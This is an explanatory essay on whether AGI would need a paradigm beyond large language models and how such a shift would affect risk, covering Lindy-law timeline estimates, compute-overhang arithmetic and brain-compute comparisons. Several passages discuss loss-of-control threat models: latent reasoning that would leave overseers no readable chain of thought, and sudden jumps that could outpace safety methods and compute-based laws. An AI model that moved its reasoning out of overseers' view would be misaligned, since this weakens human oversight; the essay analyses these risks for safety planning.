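# Would a shift to new AI architectures raise or lower the risk from AI?

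## What would count as a new AI paradigm, and why might it change the risk?

Today's best-known AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text, often alongside images and other data, and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Some researchers expect LLMs to grow into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a capable person can do, and much of the worry about losing control of AI starts from that expectation. Others think AGI needs a new paradigm. By this they mean a change in the network's design, what developers train it to do, what it learns from or how it reasons, large enough that what people have learned about LLMs may no longer apply.

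People also disagree about how such a change would affect the risk. A new kind of system might be easier to inspect and control than an LLM. It might also arrive suddenly, and safety methods and laws designed for LLMs might not work for it.

LLMs are still improving fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, found rapid but uneven progress up to December 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from later in 2026, says LLMs still seem to improve as they are scaled up. What happens if they fall short is therefore a hypothetical question.

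### How developers make a language model

Almost all LLMs use a network design called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* as a tool for machine translation. Software first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. In every layer of the network, each position in the text then produces three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the network multiplies its query with the keys of the positions it may draw on, scales the results and converts them into weights that add up to one. The position receives the values, mixed in those proportions. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V and with d_k as the length of a key:

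Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

In a model that writes text, a mask blocks every later position, so that each prediction depends only on what came before.

Older recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A recurrent layer therefore needs n sequential steps for a text of n tokens, whereas a transformer layer processes all n together, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. But the computation attention requires grows with the square of n, while a recurrent layer's grows only in proportion to n.

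Developers then train the transformer on text, in a stage called pre-training. The network gives every possible next token a probability. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that really follows, then adjusts the weights to make that token a little more likely. Developers keep the details secret for most leading models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage. Its larger model has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens in the main run. Pre-training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 graphics chips. This included two short extra stages, one on material chosen for maths, code and general knowledge and one on long documents. The whole process took 56 days, at a rental price of about $2.75 million.

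Compute is the calculation that goes into training or running a system, usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, puts the main Olmo 3 training run at about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

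After pre-training, a model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. So developers train it on examples of requests with good answers, then on judgements about which of two answers is better. They can use those judgements for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This stage includes much of the practical work of alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend.

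The newest large addition to the recipe is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pre-trained model, skipped the instruction stage and gave it problems in maths, coding and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the attempt had the required format, and from the resulting rewards r the training program gave attempt i the score

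A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Accuracy on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The model wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each answer. As training went on, this text grew longer, and the model began to check its own steps and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it worked examples of how to reason. It also began to mix English and Chinese in the same passage. For the final version, the DeepSeek team added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but performance slightly worse. Whether a model's reasoning is readable therefore depends partly on whether developers are willing to give up some performance for it.

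### Four things that could change

The architecture is the set of calculations that the network performs, such as attention. A different architecture could reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and researchers' tools for looking inside transformers might not work on it. The training objective is what counts as success during training. LLMs are mostly trained to predict the next token, but a developer could instead train a network to restore a damaged passage or to predict what happens next in a video.

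An LLM learns mainly from things that people have written. A system that learned mainly from the results of its own actions might find strategies, good or bad, that no person has described. Today's leading models also do a good part of their reasoning in words, and developers would have no such text to read if a system reasoned entirely in internal numbers.

Any of these can change without the others. A developer can train a recurrent network on the same text as a transformer and have it reason in words, which produces a new architecture that otherwise behaves in familiar ways. A transformer could in principle learn from experience alone. "New architecture" is therefore an imprecise name for what the sceptics have in mind, and the change that matters most for control may well be to something other than the architecture.

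The recipe is also already changing. Models now learn things nobody wrote down by practicing on tasks whose results can be checked, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra compute when the model is used. Whether that counts as the same paradigm is a matter of degree. Astral Codex Ten describes AI methods as a family tree that runs from the neural networks of the 1950s through the deep learning of about 2010 and the transformer of 2017 to the chains of thought of 2024. The question of whether we need a new paradigm then becomes how far back AGI would branch off. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, would keep deep learning and branch off before LLMs. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of LLMs, wants to combine deep learning with something else.

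### The main candidates

State-space models such as Mamba and modern recurrent networks such as RWKV are the alternatives closest to today's approach. They replace attention over the whole text with a running state, so long texts take less computation, but developers train them on the same data and in the same way as transformers. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, judged that several of these designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, and inferred that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the whole approach might share one bottleneck, but neither commenter offered measurements.

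Text diffusion models start from a masked or scrambled passage and fill in or correct many positions at once over repeated passes, whereas an ordinary LLM writes from left to right. Many diffusion models still use a transformer.

Latent reasoning means reasoning in a network's internal numbers, without writing the steps out in words. Pathway is one company that wants to move beyond transformers to models that reason this way and learn from experience. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, spoke to Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?*

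LeCun's proposal centres on a world model, the part of a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. It would learn largely from video and other sensor data. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026) explains that it would predict an abstract summary of a scene and ignore details such as the movement of leaves on a tree. Observer reported that LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build such systems.

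In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call for agents that learn over months or years from the results of their actions. Rewards would come from measured effects, such as a pupil's exam results, instead of a rater's opinion. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. They also think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, so the agents they propose could use latent reasoning. But they believe today's technology is a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms, and they cite DeepSeek's results as an early sign of the shift to learning from experience.

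Brain-like AGI is the furthest away. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes uses the term for an AI that would learn the way he thinks the human brain does, by reinforcement learning with a world model and without imitating text. He describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units that run more or less one learning algorithm, which nobody has yet worked out. There is no prototype, and his main evidence that the method exists is the brain. Some of his readers doubt that the brain is evidence of a different method, since the cortex may be doing much the same kind of thing as existing neural networks.

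Set against today's recipe, the candidates differ roughly as follows.

| Candidate | Architecture | Training objective | Main source of learning | Where reasoning happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's LLMs | Transformer | Next token, then rewards | Human text, then checkable tasks | Partly in words |
| State-space and recurrent models | Running state | As today | As today | As today |
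| Text diffusion models | Often a transformer | Repair of damaged text | Human text | In drafts of the text |
| Latent reasoning | Varies | Varies | Mostly human text so far | Internal numbers |
| LeCun's world models | Several linked modules | Prediction of abstract states | Video and sensor data | Search over predicted outcomes |
| Learning from experience | Open | Rewards from the environment | The system's own actions | Whatever form works best |
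| Brain-like AGI | Unknown | Rewards plus prediction | The system's own experience | Internal numbers |

### The sceptic's inference

Many people who doubt LLMs conclude that there is little to fear. Spelled out, the reasoning goes:

1. LLMs will not become agents capable enough to be dangerous.
2. A dangerous agent would therefore need a new kind of AI.
3. So the danger is remote or small.

One of Byrnes's commenters reasoned in just this way and called the result "a big sigh of relief".

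LeCun and Byrnes both hold something like the opening premise, and so, it seems, do some people who built LLMs. Jerry Tworek, once among the firmest believers in reinforcement learning at OpenAI, now thinks that it has not led to AGI, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese news report. But a plateau would not remove the dangers of current systems, because a system can fall well short of general intelligence and still do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks.

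The larger gap is between the second line and the third. The danger is remote only if the new kind of AI is a long way off. The delay helps only if people also get some warning, and act on it, between the first signs of the new method and the point at which it becomes dangerous. Even then, the danger is small only if the new system is no harder to control than an LLM. These are claims about a technology that does not exist yet, so findings about the limits of LLMs cannot establish them.

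Byrnes accepts the first two lines but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, partly because he guesses that brain-like AGI could train on about one gaming graphics card. LeCun agrees with him about LLMs but expects his own design to be controllable, so people who share a view of LLMs can still disagree widely about risk. The pessimistic argument is also incomplete, because a new system isn't necessarily a more dangerous one. Another of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that LLMs have many possible successors, and some may be safer than others.

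Whether a new paradigm would raise or lower the risk turns on five points:

- When would the shift come? A breakthrough thirty years away leaves time for research and law-making that a breakthrough three years away does not.
- How abruptly would it change what AI can do? People have had years to study LLMs while these grew. A new method could start on the computers that companies bought for LLMs, and the same slow build-up might not happen again.
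- Who would make it? The most capable LLMs come from a handful of rich companies, most of which employ safety staff. A method that needs little compute could come from almost anyone.
- Would today's safety methods still work? Reading a chain of thought requires that there be one, whereas a test of behaviour needs only a system to test.
- Would today's rules still apply? A law that covers models above a certain amount of training compute could miss an equally capable system that needs far less.

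## If dangerous AI needs a breakthrough, how much time does that buy?

Sceptics can take comfort in the need for a breakthrough only if it is far away. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that it may not be. He estimates a 25% chance that someone will make the necessary advance within three to five years, even if AGI requires one as large as the transformer or deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers).

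### The Lindy calculation

Alexander's figures come from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The transformer has been the latest advance of its size for nine years, so he expects about nine more before the next one. Deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has been the latest advance of its own size for sixteen years, so he expects sixteen more.

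The law follows from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the wait. Let a be the years that have passed since the last advance and T the full length of the wait, which nobody knows. The fraction of the wait already over, a/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t more years if T is at most a + t, which is the same as saying that a/T is at least a/(a + t). So

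P(advance within t years) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

This chance reaches one half at t = a, the median, and one quarter at t = a/3. Those times are nine and three years for the transformer, and sixteen and a little over five years for deep learning.

The 25% point is less than half the median because the distribution has a long tail. The tail also has a less alarming implication that Alexander doesn't spell out. The chance that the advance has arrived reaches 75% only when t = 3a, so there is a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of deep learning takes more than 48 years.

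He thinks the wait will be shorter than the law implies. Good ideas may get harder to find as a field ages, but fields also attract more researchers, and he believes the two effects usually cancel out. In AI the number of researchers has grown unusually fast, and he expects AI systems to contribute to the research too.

Alexander also remarks that three to five years is about how long people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI think it will take. But that is presumably their central guess, while for him it is the 25% point. His central guesses are nine and sixteen years. On his numbers, the need for a new paradigm probably gives some extra time, but there is a one-in-four chance that it gives almost none.

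### Which advance to count from

The answer depends heavily on which past advance we expect the missing breakthrough to resemble. Here is the same formula applied to every advance on Alexander's list, counting to 2026.

| Latest advance of similar size | Date | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
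| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (an early layered neural network) | 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
| Neural networks | 1950s | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

Small disagreements over dates have little effect. Byrnes counts LLMs from 2018 rather than 2017, which moves the 25% point by four months, whereas switching from one row to another can move it by decades.

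Alexander stops at deep learning because the human brain is a neural network and has general intelligence. He infers that AGI will very likely use neural networks too, and he thinks deep learning is a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer. Byrnes would dispute the claim about deep learning. If the cortex's learning algorithm is as far from today's methods as Byrnes believes, the deep learning row may not be the right one.

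The list was also drawn up in hindsight. It contains the ancestors of today's LLMs, so it leaves out research that led nowhere, and recent steps may look larger now than they will in 2050. One could instead count how often big advances arrive. Between 1967 and 2026, the list has two that are at least as large as the transformer, or about one every 30 years. If such advances come at random at that constant rate, there is a 25% chance of another within about eight and a half years and a 50% chance within about twenty. Counting from 2010 gives one such advance in sixteen years, which shortens those times to under five years and about eleven. There are too few events to tell which count is right.

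There is a further gap in the argument, and I think it matters more than the dates. 

The formula estimates the wait for any advance of a given size, but the sceptic thinks AGI needs the particular advance that LLMs lack. The next idea as important as the transformer might make AI cheaper or better at video without making it AGI. In the deep learning row, the chance of an advance within ten years is 38%. If only half of such advances would be enough for AGI, the chance falls to about 19%, and it falls further if AGI needs several advances in succession.

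### Whether laboratories would simply switch

Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on Lindy's law. He says the frontier laboratories have no reason to risk switching to anything else while LLMs keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he says, they will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have until one works, and progress will then resume where it left off, at the same rate. He concludes that the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even for someone who thinks LLMs will fail.

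One debater in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, as a sign that the leading companies are willing to change their methods when returns diminish. But o1 was a small change, a new way to train and use an LLM, so it is weak evidence that these companies could quickly replace LLMs with something as different as LeCun's world models.

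The argument also depends on one of the existing proposals working. Alexander's own list has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, so a field can go a long time without its next big advance. He could reply that researchers then lacked the computers to make neural networks work, and that this obstacle has gone. That reply is fair if the breakthrough will come from a known idea that nobody has tried at scale, but not if it requires an idea nobody has had yet, which is what Byrnes believes about the cortex.

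### Whether the failure of LLMs should lengthen forecasts

Cole Wyeth, the commenter under Byrnes's essay who felt the "big sigh of relief", argues that people expect AGI very soon only because LLMs have been successful. Without that success, he sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next five or ten years. He points out that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. And if LLMs showed some intelligent behaviour before they stalled, he argues, that wouldn't mean only one insight was missing.

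As a matter of probability, Wyeth is right about the direction. Suppose someone gives LLMs a 50% chance of reaching AGI within ten years, and gives other methods a 20% chance if LLMs fail. Their total is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

If they then learn that LLMs have failed, their forecast falls from 60% to 20%. Anyone who thought LLMs had a real chance should push their dates back on learning that LLMs don't. How far to push them back is still disputed, and depends on the second number.

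Another commenter argued that the number should stay well above zero because training runs that use about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime have recently become cheap, so researchers can afford many experiments at that scale. Wyeth asked why the comparison should be to a single lifetime, when evolution also shaped the brain and drew on far more data. The other commenter gave some weight to both, but less to evolution, which he considered extremely inefficient. He estimated the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if LLM progress fizzled out, depending on how it fizzled. Wyeth replied that he wasn't sure they disagreed.

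So two people who started on opposite sides ended up fairly close together, at a figure high enough to matter but too low to be a forecast of imminent AGI. It is also close to the 19% above, but only because of the assumption that half of all large advances would be enough.

The wait would also depend on how investors react if LLMs fall short. LeCun has said that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, an idea he called "complete BS" in a talk reported by Brown University (2026). If he is right, investors could stop funding AI research, which would lengthen the wait. They could also decide that they merely backed the wrong design and fund the search for its replacement. The billion dollars invested in LeCun's own company suggests that some are already hedging this way.

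### Dates from people who expect a new paradigm

LeCun gives no precise date for human-level AI. In June 2026 he ruled out a "country of geniuses in a data center" for the following year, according to Observer. He was also less critical of LLMs than he had been at Brown, and said better language models could be one path, though a slow one.

LeCun has indicated that his company may have no product for about five years, according to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies. FutureSearch's own median forecast for the company's first public release is May 2028. It gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028, and winning on one benchmark is a much lower bar than AGI.

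Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the next paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he said that neither he nor anyone else knew. It could come early because it took only five years to get from a world without LLMs to GPT-4, and much of that time went on building data centres and training experts, which the next paradigm could inherit. It could come late because even simple ideas can take a long time to find. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations, confused people for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced an elegant framework for it. Lindy's law supports less confidence in Byrnes's range. The deep learning row puts only about 37% of the probability between 5 and 25 years, and about the same beyond 25.

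Silver and Sutton, who would build on today's technology, expect a shorter wait. All of these people favour a particular approach, and LeCun is raising money for his, so their dates aren't independent evidence. The dates are also uncertain. The debater who was impressed by o1 acknowledged that his median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was either decades away or less than ten years away, depending on which colleagues he had talked to.

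### Whether LLMs could shorten the wait

LLMs might fall short of AGI and still help researchers find the architecture that succeeds them. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on internet forums, doubts that automated research would change much. Ruthenis argues that an AI trained to do what today's researchers do would improve models in the same ways, only faster. This would lead to runaway progress only if current methods would eventually have produced it anyway. Otherwise, the field would just reach the limits of LLMs sooner.

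Byrnes also expects LLMs to help little in finding a new paradigm. He puts them in the same class as earlier research aids such as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. Wyeth added that an LLM would presumably have to surpass human researchers before it could invent a better paradigm by itself, and LLM sceptics don't expect that to happen.

These arguments are about having the idea, but research also involves writing code and running experiments. An LLM that is good at coding can do that work for a world model as well as for another LLM. So a sceptic could be right that LLMs will never be original and still underestimate how much they speed up a breakthrough. Suppose a breakthrough would take ten years without their help, five to find the idea and five to build and test it. If LLMs make the second part ten times faster and don't speed up the first, the wait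 drops to five and a half years. If finding the idea takes nearly all of the ten years, the wait hardly drops at all.

### What the extra years are worth

More time helps safety only if people can use it. Under Lindy's law, though, each year without a breakthrough makes the next one look further off. If five more years pass without an advance as large as the transformer, the median wait for one rises from nine years to fourteen. Someone who based their safety efforts on that forecast would do less each year until the breakthrough came.

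Byrnes thinks people should prepare for AGI now even if it arrives at the far end of his range, since they already plan 25 years ahead for climate change, infrastructure and their own retirement. But retirement is easier to plan for, because people know roughly what it will involve. If nobody knows which AI design will succeed, researchers can do work that would suit almost any system, such as developing better tests of behaviour, or they can bet on one design.

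Byrnes has made such a bet. He studies how the brain produces human social instincts, such as wanting to be kind to friends, hoping to give a future AI something similar. If the next paradigm learns by trial and error as he expects, ten extra years of that research could be very valuable. But if the next paradigm turns out to be a text diffusion model trained on human writing, most of the work would be irrelevant, and people would begin preparing for that system only once they recognised it.

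## Could a more efficient architecture turn existing computers into a sudden jump?

If someone found a method that needs far less compute, companies could immediately train or run it at large scale in the data centres they built for LLMs. People call this a compute overhang.

"Overhang" covers two different situations. In a training overhang, the first serious attempt at the new method can use far more compute than it needs. In a copying overhang, whoever trains one such system can immediately run many copies of it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term in the copying sense, and contrasts it with a case where the software arrives while suitable hardware still costs a lot, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

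### The arithmetic of an overhang

Researchers usually describe a training overhang with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × physical compute

If a new method is 1,000 times as efficient as the old one, a company that can afford 10²⁶ FLOP can get results that would have taken 10²⁹ FLOP with the old method. The compute behind leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so getting the same improvement by buying more hardware would have taken nearly five years.

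The formula only works if the old method could eventually have reached AGI. If the sceptics are right that LLMs level off below AGI, no amount of compute would get an LLM there, so the efficiency gain at that level is infinite and the formula can't be used to estimate the size of the jump. The outcome would then depend on whether the new method needs more or less compute than people already have.

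For copies, let F be the FLOP used in training, T the length of the training run in seconds, and r the FLOP per second that one copy needs. The chips that did the training supply F/T FLOP per second, so they can afterwards run

N = F / (T × r) copies

A person learns and acts with the same brain, so for a human F/r is just the time spent learning, about a billion seconds or 31 years. If a system with that ratio took a month to train, its training chips could then run about 400 copies at human speed. Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that extrapolating from language models gives a ratio about ten million times higher, and he has no good explanation for the difference. At that ratio, the same chips could run about four billion copies. So if a system learned with as little compute as a person, its training chips could run fewer copies of it, although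 its owner might have many other chips to run it on.

### What happened when the transformer replaced the LSTM

The last big change of architecture, from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to transformers, gives some idea of how large an efficiency gain can be. LSTMs are the recurrent design that many language models used before transformers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text, with the same amount of tuning. They then compared how much compute each design needed to reach a given loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

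An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to reach the same loss as a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. To match the lower loss of a transformer trained with about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP, an LSTM needed 26 times as much.

The gap widens because loss falls faster with compute for a transformer than for an LSTM. Above a floor that neither design can get below, the loss of each falls roughly as a power of compute, C^(−a) for the transformer and C^(−b) for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's efficiency gain grows as C^(a/b − 1). The two measured gaps give the value of that exponent:

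log(26/6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.42

Carrying the trend on to 10²³ FLOP gives

6.3 × (10²³ / 10¹⁵)^0.42 ≈ 14,000

The paper's own total for 2×10²³ FLOP is 21,400. This includes a factor of two, which Gundlach and colleagues took from other studies, for "mixture of experts" models that use only part of the network on each token. They call 2×10²³ FLOP the frontier of 2025, but that is the trend across notable models, and the largest training runs used several hundred times more.

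These totals are fragile because they depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out in a review that none of the experiments went beyond about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which leaves five orders of magnitude with no data. The gain at 10²³ FLOP would be about 1,600 if the true exponent were 0.3, and about 63,000 if it were 0.5. Gundlach and colleagues call their experiments small compared with more recent scaling studies, and acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few people have studied how LSTMs scale.

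Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave about a 91-fold gain at the scale of models in 2017, when it appeared. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, compared 103 published transformers with 127 other models and put the gain at 7.2-fold, with a plausible range from 3.3 to 46. So the transformer's initial gain was probably between a few-fold and a hundredfold. If the gain later reached thousands, it did so because people built bigger computers over the following years.

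### Why a gain that grows with scale cuts both ways

The transformer's gains came fairly gradually because the computers needed to achieve them had yet to be built. Those computers now exist, so a successor's gains might come more suddenly. Someone testing the transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have seen a sixfold gain, which is useful but hardly alarming. If a new design's advantage grew as steeply with scale, its inventors might think it a minor improvement until somebody tried it in a large data centre. Some designs could even do worse than today's in small tests and better in large ones.

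The jump would be larger if the architecture were found later, when people could use it with more compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that a discovery that would bring a threefold improvement today could bring a hundredfold improvement if made later.

But Forethought also gives a reason to think that very large gains won't stay hidden for long. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten the LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly have missed it. As computing power grows, such an idea becomes both more valuable and easier to notice. This is reassuring about ideas that people are already testing, but it doesn't help with ideas that nobody has had yet.

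Gains that depend on scale also fit poorly with Byrnes's picture of AGI on very little hardware. For a computer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP, Forethought calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' figures that methods improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, compared with 21,400-fold at the frontier. Nearly all of that 155-fold improvement came from the switch to transformers. Recent history therefore offers more support for a jump in a giant data centre than for one on a desktop computer.

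### How big a jump would be next to ordinary progress

AI methods improve every year anyway, so a sudden 1,000-fold gain in efficiency matters only to the extent that it exceeds normal progress. Estimates differ on how many years of that progress it would equal.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Years of progress in a gain of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.2 times | 8.6 |
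| Typical of three estimates that Byrnes compared | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 3.0 |
| MIRI's expectation for the coming year | 20 times | 2.3 |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60 times | 1.7 |

Byrnes makes his comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives its figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. These figures measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls, not how quickly the best models improve.

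Each row is too uncertain to rely on heavily by itself. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 50 times a year for its best guess, MIRI gives 2 to 200 for its expectation, and the studies that Epoch AI reviewed differ even more. But on most of these figures, a 1,000-fold gain would compress two to nine years of progress into the time it takes to put the new method to use. That would be a serious shock to anyone whose plans assume steady improvement.

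Much of the ordinary progress may also have little to do with architecture. AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large part of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. He says he is fairly sure of this from experience but gives no detailed evidence. Epoch AI finds the idea plausible. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, it would have grown a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs aren't that different. Data can have a very large effect. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger model, BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

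If Millidge is right, new architectures have contributed less than the yearly figures suggest, so those figures are poor evidence that another new architecture would bring a huge gain. The transformer is the main exception, but it is only one case.

### Byrnes's case for a thousandfold gain

Byrnes's forecast is far more extreme than anything in this record. He guesses that the next paradigm will reach human-level AGI with about a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, trained mostly in that year, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess implies roughly 2×10²² FLOP for a more capable system.

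He starts by estimating that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses (the connections between nerve cells) every second. Allowing one FLOP for each signal gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He thinks the true requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a computer could run the brain's learning algorithm directly instead of imitating nerve cells. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers vastly faster by doing it directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them.

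*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* notes that the Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card in January 2023, performs about 8×10¹³ FLOP per second. It gives a 75% chance that a PC with this card could run, at human speed, an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann.

His training figures are only roughly consistent. He expects training to take "many months" on one such card, but 2×10²² FLOP at 8×10¹³ FLOP per second would take more than seven years. The card can run up to about ten times faster on low-precision arithmetic, which would cut the time to roughly nine months. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 and to train the system in perhaps a couple of weeks, though ten H100s at full speed would need a little over three weeks.

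A more important qualification is that Byrnes asks in the 2023 essay what it would take to run an AGI after people, or the AGI itself, have spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. But an overhang depends on how efficient the method is when someone first gets it to work. He replies that the first AGI may well come from a start-up or university group, which would have to fit it onto a small number of chips from the start. He also thinks researchers will find most of the easy efficiency gains while the method still looks irrelevant to AGI, because nobody would wait for a year-long training run if a few months of work could shorten it. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a small group builds AGI first. A company with a huge data centre could succeed with a wasteful version, and efficiency would then improve after AGI arrived.

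Byrnes reports a much higher estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. Their median was 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per second for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, about 3,000 times his figure, even though their definition of AGI was easier to meet than his. He suspects they assumed no important change in method, which would make their answer irrelevant to a new paradigm.

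The deeper disagreement, which Wyeth raised, is over how much evolution contributed. If selection filled the brain with finely adjusted machinery, programmers would have to rediscover it. Byrnes doubts there is that much to rediscover, because the genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. He thinks a small team could work out the necessary settings by trial and error.

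### A human lifetime in an hour

Byrnes doesn't have to be right about gaming cards for an overhang to exist. One of his commenters put the compute of a human lifetime at perhaps 3×10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. Suppose a company has 200,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and keeps them 40% busy. Together they supply

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8×10¹⁹ FLOP per second

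and they get through 3×10²³ FLOP in 3,750 seconds, or just over an hour.

That answer depends heavily on the estimate for the brain. In a long report on the question, Joe Carlsmith considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second and 1 to 100 FLOP for each. In his summary, *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, he gave a less than 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. Here is what a billion seconds of learning would take on the same 200,000 chips.

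| Compute needed to match the brain, per second | Total for a billion seconds | Time on 200,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ FLOP (Carlsmith's lowest combination) | 10²² FLOP | 2 minutes |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP (Byrnes's upper limit) | 10²³ FLOP | 21 minutes |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP (Carlsmith's highest combination) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 weeks |
| 10²¹ FLOP (Carlsmith gives under 10% to more than this) | 10³⁰ FLOP | 400 years |

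A large company could already afford the training run in every row except the last. So if a lifetime of learning is the right comparison, the training overhang already exists and only the algorithm is missing. Byrnes uses this to argue against people who say it would be safer to invent AGI sooner, before the stock of chips grows further. He thinks it is already too late to avoid the overhang that way.

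The one-hour figure is only a calculation, though, and a real training run would take longer. Fitting 31 years of experience into one hour means speeding it up about 270,000 times. This is possible only if the system can learn from many experiences in parallel and those experiences can be supplied fast enough.

### What could slow the jump down

For existing computers to produce a sudden jump, their owners must be able to divert them to the new architecture. If companies already use nearly all their chips to train LLMs and serve customers, a new method has to displace some of that work. This is a weak obstacle to training, since a company can interrupt other work for an hour or a fortnight. It is a stronger obstacle to permanently running hundreds of thousands of copies of the new AI, which would take chips away from paying customers. The owners would presumably do this if the copies earned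 more than the customers paid, but probably in stages.

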